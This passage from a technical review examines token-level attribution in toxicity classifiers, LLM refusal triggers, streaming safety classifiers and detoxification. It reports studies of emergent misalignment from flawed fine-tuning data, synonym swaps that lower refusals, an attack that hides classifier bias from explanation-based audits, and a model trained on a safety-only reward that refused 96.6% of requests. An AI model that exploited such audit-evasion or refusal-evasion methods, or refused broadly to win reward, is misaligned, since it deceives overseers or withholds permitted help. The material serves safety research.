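People also disagree about which words matter most. In *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026), two experienced annotators ranked the words in 100 HateXplain posts by their importance to the label. Their rankings had an overlap score of 0.62 for hateful text and 0.72 for positive product reviews, where 1 means identical rankings. A word-scoring method can't be expected to match human judgement more closely than people match each other. One hateful post in the dataset blames refugees for "sucking up all the oxygen". GPT-4.1 ranked "refugees" first, then "fault", "sucking" and "oxygen", none of which is offensive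 alone.

Word scores also depend on the unit being scored. Chinese language models usually treat each character as a token, but a toxic expression often takes several characters, and Li, Shou and colleagues (2026) show in *ToxiTrace* how this fragments the scores. They computed three kinds of attribution for a classifier trained only on whole-sentence labels, then compared the highest-scoring characters with spans marked in 2,533 toxic texts.

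| Method | F1 for toxic characters |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 33.2 |
| LIME, which fits an additive model to altered copies | 47.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.9 |
| ToxiTrace | 77.6 |

ToxiTrace trains the classifier to respond more strongly to spans that a larger language model has marked as toxic, then extracts unbroken stretches of text instead of separate characters. Extracting unbroken stretches without the extra training raised the classifier's F1 from 43.0 to 55.2, so part of the low score came from extracting separate characters.

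An attribution method can match human spans poorly and still be right about the classifier, which may rely on characters that people wouldn't mark. Li and colleagues therefore also hid the extracted spans, and the toxicity score fell more for the classifier trained with ToxiTrace than for the ordinary one. Hiding the same number of random characters raised the average score from 0.887 to 0.902. The extracted spans evidently affect the score, but hiding a whole span at once doesn't show how its characters combine.

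### Where word lists do well

A great deal of toxic language is explicit, which gives word scores an advantage. Atil and colleagues counted 7,065 spans in TRuST but only 1,334 different ones, and a few slurs, swear words and insults such as "stupid" and "idiot" dominate. A table with accurate scores for a few hundred words could cover much of what the annotators marked.

The experiment by Kennedy and colleagues gives a rough measure of how well single words can predict hate speech. Their logistic regression on word counts, which is additive in log-odds, reached an F1 of 59.6 on the Gab posts and 45.2 on Stormfront, compared with 67.9 and 55.4 for BERT. Single words thus captured most of what BERT could detect, and BERT's lead may reflect its earlier training on ordinary text as well as its use of word combinations. The gap was much wider when the models trained on Stormfront were tested on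 news articles, where logistic regression classified 66.8% correctly and BERT 92.3%.

A banned-word list is cruder still, since every word on it gets the same score. Hartvigsen and colleagues applied their profanity list to ten earlier datasets. In two widely used collections of tweets, only 30.2% and 26.1% of the posts contained no listed word, compared with 82% to 99% in several others. If these figures cover all posts, as the ToxiGen figure does, the list would flag about 70% of the first collection. Only 5% of that collection is hateful, so at most about 7% of the flagged posts could be hateful. If the figures cover only hateful posts, the list would flag about 70% of the hateful posts in the first collection, but we could not tell how many harmless posts it would also flag.

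A word list can be better at catching offensive language in general than hate against a group, because a swear word is often enough to make a post offensive, but hate speech also needs a target. Lists are less effective at preventing toxic output from a language model, which can phrase an insult in other words. The blocklist in *RealToxicityPrompts* reduced GPT-2's toxic output only slightly.

Existing datasets can also make word scores look more accurate than they are. Hate speech is rare in random samples, so researchers have often collected posts by searching for slurs and other keywords. These searches leave out hateful posts that contain none of the keywords, so the datasets include few of the posts that a word list would miss on a real platform.

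## Word and token effects in current language models

A language model that refuses a harmless request because of one alarming word makes much the same mistake as a classifier that flags a reclaimed slur. Researchers can study both mistakes by changing the word and recording whether the language model still refuses or how the classifier's toxicity score changes. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, November 2026) tests refusals this way in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

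### How much of a word's effect depends on the prompt

They developed the method on one model, Qwen3.5-4B. They paired 24 alarming words with neutral words of matching length, such as "bomb" with "garden" and "illegal" with "compass", and appended each word to each of 96 prompts. This crossed design gives 2,304 combinations of word pair and prompt.

For each combination, they compared the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it has computed by the end of the prompt, just before it starts to answer. Let D(p, w) be the state with the alarming word minus the state with its neutral partner, for prompt p and word pair w. They split this change into four parts:

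D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w).

Here μ is the average change over all combinations. A(p) is the average for prompt p minus μ, and B(w) is the average for word pair w minus μ. I(p, w) is what remains. They did this at the last two positions before the answer.

| Part of the change | Share, first position | Share, second position |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all combinations (μ) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
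| Prompt (A) | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Word (B) | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Word by prompt (I) | 0.23 | 0.30 |

These are shares of the squared length of the change in the internal state, not of refusal rates. The 0.15 for words doesn't mean that word choice explains 15% of refusals, because much of the state may be unrelated to refusing.

Zhang and colleagues call only the last part an interaction. But D compares two versions of the same prompt, so it is already a token effect. If the effects of words and prompts added up in the internal state, D would be the same for every prompt, and both A and I would be zero. By that standard, the interaction between words and prompts makes up 0.55 of the change at the first position and 0.63 at the second. A table with one entry per word could capture only the remaining 0.45 and 0.37.

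The shared part makes such a table worth trying. For 21 of the 24 words, the average change pointed in nearly the same direction as μ, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.82, where 1 means identical directions. The direction also affects behaviour. Adding half of μ to the model's state raised the refusal rate on 256 harmless prompts by 5.8 percentage points.

Refusals also show an interaction between prompts and words. The team subtracted each prompt's average and each word's average from both the shift along μ and the change in the refusal rate. The residuals had a correlation of 0.65 on combinations whose prompts and words were not used to set the direction. Some words therefore raise refusal in certain prompts by more than these averages would suggest, and the internal shift helps to predict in which combinations this happens.

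### A table of 71,583 words

A word's score is the average shift along μ in Qwen3.5-4B's state when the word is appended to 48 harmless prompts that the model refuses. The score is thus an average token effect that uses the internal shift instead of an attribute score. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes have the highest scores.

The ranking is very stable for prompts of this kind. When the team split the 48 prompts in half and built a table from each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

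The table also predicts refusals. The team appended 40 words to 64 new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Half of the prompts were harmless. The table's ranking of the words had a correlation of 0.92 with their average effects on refusal, and words from the top 1% of the table raised refusal by 37 points. In the other seven models, each with its own table, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

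The 40 words spanned the whole table, including both extremes, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. But 80% of words score between −0.43 and 0.15, on a scale that runs from −3.82 to 1.05. The test is weaker evidence of how well the table predicts refusal for these words.

The ranking depends on the set of prompts. The team built a second table for the same model from 40 harmless prompts that it almost never refuses. Results from the two halves of this set correlated at 0.93, but the second table correlated with the first at only 0.32. The figures below are percentiles, so 97 means the word scored higher than 97% of the words in the table.

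| Word | Table from refused prompts | Table from answered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| shoot | 91 | 25 |

Each table is reliable, but only for its own kind of prompt, as expected if averages depend on the mix of contexts. Agreement between two halves of a prompt set shows that the set is large enough to even out chance differences between its prompts, but not that the ranking holds for other prompts. On the 40 test words, the second table's correlation with refusal was only 0.55, partly because it gave high scores to words like "proteins" and "phytoplankton", which left refusal unchanged.

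Appending a word can also change what the prompt asks for. The ten highest-scoring words in the second table raised the refusal rate on 20 harmless prompts by 37 points compared with their neutral partners. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model discussed the appended word as part of the request. Someone who ends an ordinary question with a sexual term may seem to be asking for sexual content, so some of these refusals may have been reasonable.

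### Replacing a word in a natural prompt

Replacing a word that belongs in the sentence is a better test of unnecessary refusal. For about 250 harmless prompts per model, the team picked the content word with the highest score in that model's table. Another language model suggested synonyms, and the team substituted the one with the lowest score in the table. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 1 to 5 points when the team instead replaced the word whose score was closest to zero. The table therefore helps find the word that triggers a refusal.

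The table is much less useful for predicting how much a particular replacement will lower refusal. Across prompts, the difference between the two words' table scores barely correlated with the drop in refusal (−0.05 to 0.16). The shift that the team measured in the prompt itself was a much better predictor, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.80. A random synonym from the same list lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and the lowest-scoring synonym lowered it by only 2 to 8 points more.

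Part of the reason may be that the team always replaced a high-scoring word with a low-scoring one, so the differences in score may have been too similar to rank anything. The table might work better on a more varied set of replacements. But the words were also used differently here than in the table, where each was added to the end of the prompt.

Many of the synonyms changed the meaning of the prompt. In an independent check, GPT-6 Luna judged that only 33% of the altered prompts still made the same request, and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that 53% did. When neutral words were replaced, both models judged that more than 80% did. Among the prompts that both models judged to make the same request, the synonyms still lowered refusal by 5 to 20 points, so the changes in meaning don't explain the whole effect.

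Measuring the internal shift requires access to the model's activations. An outside auditor can instead sample several answers to each version of a prompt and compare the refusal rates, which also measures the outcome directly.

### Other experiments that vary words and contexts

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models as hate speech classifiers using a crossed design. They filled each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck with the names of seven groups in turn. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck, yet changing only the group's name changed the classification of between 0.9% and 10.5% of the hateful templates.

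The model Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates (9.2%) when they were about women, compared with an average of about 1% for the other groups. It classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful but not the same sentence about women. The average effect of about 8 points therefore comes from the classification changing in a few dozen templates and staying the same in nearly all the rest.

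A word's effect can also depend on text outside the sentence being tested, such as the instructions to the model. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, Hy4's excess error rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't list immigrants as a protected group.

Holding the template constant also reduced an apparent bias. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but on identical templates the excess was 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

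In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) varied more factors at once. They asked 16 models to do harmless classification tasks from the viewpoint of a particular kind of person, using 15 identities, three tasks and nine phrasings. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the identity and the phrasing. When the identity was "a Black person", the older Llama models refused 48% of the time and the Gemma 2 models 9%, averaged over the two more sensitive tasks. Llama 3.2 3B almost never refused, whatever the identity.

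Their regression is additive in log-odds and gives each identity a single coefficient for all models and tasks. The coefficients therefore can't show whether an identity matters more in one model than in another, even though the raw refusal rates differ greatly between models.

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) varies alarming wording and actual harm separately. Each of its 150 groups of four requests combines an alarming or neutral background sentence with a harmful or harmless question. When the background was alarming and the question harmless, refusal rates across 12 models ranged from 5% to 65%. Measuring how many of these refusals the background caused requires comparing these rates with those for the same questions with a neutral background, which the design makes possible.

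Several alarming words together may affect a model more than their separate effects suggest. *NotInject* is a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a model's instructions. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety classifier Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. If each word independently had a 1.77% chance of setting off the classifier, three words would do so about 5% of the time. But the percentages appear to represent only 2 and 12 flagged prompts, and the prompts with three such words differ from those with one in other ways, so this is weak evidence of synergy.

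### Which training tokens spread harmful behaviour

Token scores can also describe training data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Masud and Parvez, in *TAME* (September 2026), tried to identify which tokens in the data are responsible.

Context can change the effect of training data. In one experiment, training on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned, while training on the same code in an educational setting largely did not.

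They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice. For each of the 409,330 tokens in their set of flawed answers, they computed

score = log P(token after training) − log P(token before training),

where P is the probability that the model gives the token after the preceding text. The score is high if the training made the token much more likely. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score. Words of reassurance such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" were overrepresented among the highest scores, and medical terms were underrepresented.

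A high score doesn't show that training on that token caused the misalignment, because a token can become more likely when the model trains on similar tokens elsewhere in the data. Masud and Parvez therefore tested the scores by training new, smaller models. They removed the 40% of tokens with the highest scores from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the model still read those tokens but did not learn to produce them. For comparison, they trained another model with a random 40% of tokens removed from the loss.

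Each trained model then gave 100 answers to each of eight non-medical questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were misaligned. The experiment was repeated with Qwen models.

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama 1B | Misaligned answers, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% removed | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% removed | 0.4% | 0.1% |

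This is good evidence that the ranking picks out a group of tokens that matters. It doesn't validate the score of any single token, because the experiment removed about 164,000 tokens at once and measured one result. A small fraction of them could have caused all the misalignment, the effect could have been spread evenly among them, or it could have required many of them together.

The random comparison suggests some redundancy among the high-scoring tokens. Removing a random 40% of all tokens, which includes about 40% of the high-scoring ones (roughly 65,000), hardly changed the result in Llama, so the remaining high-scoring tokens were apparently enough to produce the misalignment. If so, removing any single token would probably change nothing, although removing all the high-scoring tokens nearly eliminates the behaviour. Similarly, in a comment with several insults, each insult has a token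 effect near zero because the others remain.

The same problem arises in research on whole training examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that adding up the influence of individual examples assumes they contribute independently. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores also tends to produce a redundant set, because the most influential examples are often alike.

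### Did the masked model simply learn less?

The random comparison removed the same number of tokens but not the same amount of loss. The scores correlated at 0.68 with how surprising each token was to the original model, so removing the top-scoring 40% took out many of the tokens that contributed most to training. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and suggest, but did not run, a comparison that removes equally surprising tokens.

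An earlier study, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), shows why that comparison matters. Wu, Tam and colleagues trained models on tasks such as coding and measured how much worse the models became at other tasks. For Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training on a coding dataset lowered performance on the other tasks by an average of 38%. Removing the 24% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, a selection made without regard to misalignment, eliminated the loss. It also reduced the change in the model's weights from 5.69 to 0.45 on one measure.

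The same could have happened in *TAME*. The Llama model trained without the top tokens had an average alignment score of 93.5, close to the 95.2 of the model with no further training, perhaps only because it had changed very little. However, random removal didn't help at all in *TAME*, whereas in Gemma removing a random quarter of the tokens also prevented most of the damage, reducing the loss from 38% to 9%.

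Masud and Parvez measured perplexity on held-out flawed answers to check whether the masked Llama model had still learned the medical task. Perplexity after removing the top tokens was 3.7 times as high as after random removal for words of reassurance, but only 1.3 times as high for medical terms. This suggests that the model lost little of the medical content. But without the untrained model's perplexity, it is hard to know how much the masked model had learned.

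Removing the most informative tokens might simply delay learning enough that emergent misalignment never appears. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that it appears late in training, after a model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. They also found consistent misalignment across random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, in only 2 of 12 open models. Masud and Parvez used one seed per condition, so their confidence intervals don't cover the variation between training runs. They list this as a limitation, along with using small models, a single training domain and one judge.

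### Rankings, single effects and groups

The two main studies test three different kinds of claim.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One word raises refusal more than another on average | Add both words to many new prompts and compare the averages | Zhang and colleagues' table ranks 40 words at 0.92 |
| Replacing this word will lower refusal of this prompt | Replace it in this prompt | Table scores rank the effects at −0.05 to 0.16, shifts measured in the prompt at 0.31 to 0.80 |
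| These tokens together cause a behaviour | Remove them all and compare with removing a similar group | Misaligned answers fall from 8.6% to 0.4% in TAME |

A ranking can be correct on average and still wrong for most prompts. Suppose one word raises the refusal rate by 0.9 in a third of prompts and has no effect in the others, while a second word raises it by 0.2 in every prompt. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, so the first word would rank higher in any large new sample of similar prompts, even though the second word has the larger effect in two thirds of prompts.

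Attributing a group's effect to its individual tokens requires experiments on parts of the group. In *TAME*, one could randomly split the top 40% of tokens into two halves and restore each half separately. If each half alone brought the misalignment back, the tokens would be largely redundant. If neither did but both together did, the effect would depend on restoring enough tokens or on combining tokens from both halves. Restoring only the highest-scoring tenth would test whether the scores identify the most important tokens within the group. Each experiment would need several training runs with different seeds and a comparison group of equally surprising tokens.

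## Choosing a method for the decision at hand

Whether an average token effect is good enough depends on what it is for and which mistake would do the most damage.

| Decision | Mistake that matters most | Is an average token effect enough? | Check to run first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a classifier for bias against identity terms | Missing a bias that affects harmless comments | Only if the average covers harmless comments alone | Repeat with a second replacement word |
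| Filter text | Deleting harmless text, or keeping harmful text without alarming words | Rarely | Compare the filter's decisions with human labels for whole sentences |
| Penalise a model in training | Rewarding harmful text that avoids the listed words | Sometimes, if something else checks whole outputs | Score finished outputs with a different classifier |
| Explain one flagged sentence | Blaming a word whose removal would change nothing | No | Replace the word in that sentence, alone and together with other suspects |
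| Select tokens for a later intervention | Leaving out a token that matters | Yes, as a shortlist | Test the intervention on the selected tokens together |

Auditors have an extra reason to use ordinary replacement words. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on two popular explanation methods that query a model with unnatural inputs. The attacker trains a model that discriminates on real data but not on the unnatural inputs, so the explanations make it look fair. A moderation service could in principle hide a bias in the same way from an audit that replaces words with mask symbols.

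The best evidence that token scores can work for filtering comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). They removed medical text from the training data of small language models, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

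Their classifier labelled each token using the text on both sides of it rather than a word table, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computer security depends on the context. They also extended the labels to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical. Toxicity is probably harder to filter this way. Rathi and Radford point out that the filtered training text still contains the words that make up toxic text, only in other contexts.

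When the score serves as a training penalty, one option is to measure each token's effect within the response. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines a token's reward as the change in a reward model's score when a padding token replaces it, and estimates that change from gradients to save computation. This accounts for context, but padding is meaningless filler, and the rewards can still count an interaction more than once. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward among sentences, so that no important sentence goes unrewarded, then concentrates each sentence's share on its most important tokens.

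A model can also avoid penalties on whole responses by refusing to answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, reports an experiment that rewarded a small language model only for responses one of these classifiers considered safe. The share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the reward also covered helpfulness and penalised refusals, 86.5% of responses were safe and the refusal rate was 5.3%.

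Two tools may attribute a flagged sentence's toxicity to different words. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both tools explain the same output and use the same units, then comparing their replacements and sampling errors. The tools really disagree only if a difference remains after these checks.

Mistakes matter least when the scores only produce a shortlist, as in *FORGE*, which tests each repair before keeping it.

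### What the alternatives cost

Scoring a whole comment takes one run of the classifier and includes every interaction the classifier has learned, but it doesn't show where in the comment the harm is. Scoring each token of a 20-token comment takes 21 runs. Scoring every phrase of up to three tokens takes 58 and finds combinations of neighbouring words, but not distant ones.

Another option is to add a few word pairs to the word table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, so one can measure only the pairs that seem likely to matter. The single-word entries must also change, because they already include part of the interaction. In the invented "Your wife is a pig" example, adding the interaction to the two token effects gives 2.15, but replacing both words lowers the score by only 0.75. Fitting the words and pairs together in one regression on whole-sentence scores avoids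 this overcounting.

Replacing a group of tokens together is the simplest way to detect redundancy, and it takes one extra run per group. Like the group masking in *TAME*, however, it doesn't show how much each token in the group contributed.

### Scoring a token given everything before it

The remaining alternative gives a token a different score after each different beginning. It developed out of guided decoding, which *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes as giving less weight to tokens that are likely to lead to harmful continuations. For each possible next token, the method computes

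P(token | text so far, harmless) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(harmless | text so far and token).

The first factor on the right comes from the language model, and the second from a guide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "Your wife is a", the model gives "delight" a probability of 0.30 and "pig" 0.10, and the guide estimates the chance of a harmless text as 0.95 with "delight" and 0.10 with "pig". The products are 0.285 and 0.010, so "delight" goes from three times as likely as "pig" to more than 28 times as likely. After "The farmer sold a", the guide should penalize "pig" little, if at all.

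Two early systems built the guide from extra language models, as Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, explain. GeDi trains a small model to write text with or without the attribute and uses Bayes' rule to turn its token probabilities into the second factor. If a token is much more probable in toxic writing than in non-toxic writing, that counts as evidence of toxicity. DExperts uses an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. It adds the difference between their raw token scores, z⁺ and z⁻, to the main model's raw scores z:

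new scores = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where a larger α means stronger control. Strong control can damage the text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that aggressive masking of token probabilities in a related method often made the output incoherent, so its own method adjusts only the tokens on which the two models differ most.

The second factor is hard to compute because it depends on everything the model might write next. Weng and colleagues' system, TRACE, makes the calculation manageable by simplifying both parts. A hidden Markov model, which summarises the text so far as one of a limited number of states, stands in for the language model when predicting the continuation. The classifier is a product of fixed token weights,

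P(harmless | text) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ),

which makes it an additive model in logarithms, in effect a lookup table. Weng and colleagues confirm that a neural classifier predicts toxicity better, so the fixed weights miss something. But fitting the weights takes about ten seconds, and TRACE makes generation only about 10% slower. GeDi and DExperts make it two to three times slower.

### Streaming safety classifiers

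Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still generating it. A streaming safety classifier checks the text during generation and can stop the answer partway.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard classifies the response after every token. To create training labels, its developers cut off unsafe responses after each token and had several language models continue them. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for where the response turned unsafe. The Qwen3Guard report warns that this test can flag a harmless token, because models sometimes produce harmful text whatever the last token was. The developers therefore required a second model to judge the text up to that token unsafe as well. They labeled the first token that passed both tests, and every token after it, as unsafe.

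On English responses, the 8-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for a version that reads the complete response.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train their classifier, StreamGuard, to predict the average harm score of 16 continuations of the text so far, sampled from four language models. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" should therefore score high even though it contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard's average F1 on six test sets was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Of 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of these responses, so the test provides little evidence about how well StreamGuard detects harm that appears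 late in a long answer. StreamGuard also flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless responses whose wording resembles unsafe requests.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. Their classifier checks the text at the end of each sentence, and the user sees a sentence only after it passes. It caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. On one benchmark, WildGuardTest, it caught 88.7% within two sentences, while Qwen3Guard's streaming version caught 52.8% at a similar false alarm rate.

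The two systems also had different training data, so sentence-level reading may not explain the gap. A comparison within the Qwen3Guard family is less favourable to sentence-level reading. On all five benchmarks, the version built for complete responses caught more unsafe responses within two sentences than the streaming version did, but it also raised more false alarms, so it may simply flag more readily.

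Token-level training may not be necessary. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes token labels as expensive and prone to overfitting. It instead monitors features inside an existing model, and reports that this works better than classifiers trained on token labels.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) took classifiers trained on complete responses and ran them on partial ones. Given the first 30% of a response, the classifiers ranked the rare harmful responses about 85–95% as well as they did given the whole response. They also cite a 2025 monitor trained on token-level labels, which reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) of at least 0.95 after an average of 18% of the response. Judging the prompt alone was much less informative. Labels for prompts and responses agreed in only 50.46% of 41,944 cases, mostly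 because models gave safe answers to prompts labelled malicious. Some of those prompts were attempts to hijack a model's instructions and didn't request harmful content, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Why a running score is a prediction

A streaming classifier's score after a token describes the whole text up to that point. Here is an invented example:

| Latest token | Your | wife | is | a | pig | and |
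|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

"And" has the highest score, but replacing it with "but" would hardly change anything, because the score comes from the words before it. Qwen3Guard's training labels deliberately produce this effect by marking every token after the unsafe point as unsafe. A forecast such as StreamGuard's can also be high before any harmful word appears. Both scores predict whether the response is or will become harmful, which is what a system needs to know to decide when to stop the response.

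A causal effect requires a comparison with another token in the same position. The rise from 0.10 to 0.85 at "pig" comes closer to this, because it compares "pig" with the average over tokens that might have followed "a". If the forecasts were exact, the rise would equal the effect with regenerated continuations described earlier. But StreamGuard was trained on continuations from Llama and Qwen models, so its forecasts may be wrong for a different model. It also wasn't trained to predict the difference that one token makes.

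### Whole-text and token-level control of toxicity

*Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) compares token-level guidance with methods that train a model on judgements of its whole output. Without control, 23.0% of Llama-7B's outputs on ToxiGen prompts were toxic. Guided decoding lowered this to 14.4%, reinforcement learning to 12.3%, and the paper's own method to about 11%. That method combines the two approaches, using token-level guidance while fine-tuning the model to satisfy a requirement on the complete output.

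A second experiment mixed ordinary text into the training data and also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Llama-7B toxic | Llama-7B MMLU | Falcon-7B toxic | Falcon-7B MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 23.0 | 35.1 | 14.0 | 27.2 |
| Toxic training text removed | 21.9 | 34.6 | 13.6 | 26.4 |
| Guided decoding | 16.8 | 31.1 | 7.3 | 23.6 |
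| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 9.8 | 25.4 |
| Hybrid fine-tuning | 14.2 | 33.9 | 7.3 | 26.1 |

Reinforcement learning reduced toxicity more than guided decoding on Llama but less on Falcon. Guided decoding cost the most general knowledge on both.

Weng and colleagues' newer comparison favours token-level control over DPO, a whole-text method that trains a model on pairs of complete outputs, one preferred to the other. They measured the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

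| Method | GPT-2 Large | Perplexity | Gemma-2B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.254 | 25.6 | 0.23 | 15.8 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | | |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 | | |
| DPO | 0.026 | 21.6 | 0.06 | 14.4 |
| TRACE | 0.026 | 27.5 | 0.02 | 17.7 |

TRACE matched DPO at reducing toxicity on GPT-2, beat it on Gemma, and produced more varied text on both. A stricter setting lowered TRACE's toxicity score on GPT-2 to 0.016, and a successor in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reached 0.015. Weng and colleagues ran DPO themselves but took most of the other baselines from earlier papers. Perspective API, which supplied the scores, has changed over time, so the comparisons with GeDi and DExperts are less certain than the one with DPO.

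Neither approach is consistently better across these small models. TRACE's success shows that fixed token weights can be enough for steering, because a model can usually generate a different continuation. Judging a finished sentence is harder because its words are already fixed.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor wants to know how a toxicity classifier treats "Muslim", "idiot" and "pig". The auditor collects 200 comments containing each word, and human raters sort them into harmless and hostile ones. The auditor then replaces the three words with "local", "optimist" and "rabbit", respectively. The table gives the average token effects, with the number of comments in brackets.

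| Word | Harmless comments | Hostile comments | All comments | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.30 (40) | 0.02 (160) | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| idiot | 0.56 (100) | 0.60 (100) | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| pig | 0.04 (150) | 0.60 (50) | 0.18 | 0.26 |

An auditor who accepted any word with an overall average below 0.10 would pass "Muslim", which makes harmless comments look toxic, and fail "pig", which barely affects them.

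To find out why the effect of "Muslim" nearly disappears in hostile comments, the auditor scores four versions of one sentence.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| That Muslim family is disgusting | 0.92 |
| That local family is disgusting | 0.90 |
| That Muslim family is friendly | 0.36 |
| That local family is friendly | 0.06 |

The interaction is 0.92 − 0.90 − 0.36 + 0.06 = −0.28. The name adds almost nothing when "disgusting" is also present. The interaction is also negative in log-odds, at about −1.9, so the upper limit on probabilities isn't the whole explanation. The auditor then replaces "Muslim" with "Christian" in the harmless comments and still finds an average effect of 0.22, so the classifier isn't just reacting to any mention of religion.

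The auditor reports a bias against harmless comments that mention Muslims and recommends retraining the classifier with more such comments, then repeating the test. "Idiot" can have a single score, because its effect is nearly the same in both kinds of comment. Whether "I felt like an idiot" deserves that score is a question for the moderation policy. A filter that must handle "pig" should score the whole sentence rather than give the word a single score.

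### What to report

A report of token scores should state at least the six items below. The last column continues the invented audit. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which also covers random seeds and whether randomising the model's weights changes the scores.

| Item | What to state | Example for "Muslim" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Name, version, date, and whether its training data included the test sentences | Version 3, June 2026; no overlap |
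| Replacement | The words used, or the model that supplied them and whether it could return the original word | "local", then "Christian" |
| Contexts | Source and number of sentences, and the share of each kind | 200 comments, 20% harmless |
| Scale | Probability or log-odds | Probability, with the interaction on both scales |
| Spread | Standard deviation, and separate averages for the main kinds of context | 0.12; 0.30 in harmless comments, 0.02 in hostile ones |
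| Fit of the additive model | R² on new altered copies of the sentences, and how many tokens each copy replaces | 0.61, with one or two tokens replaced |
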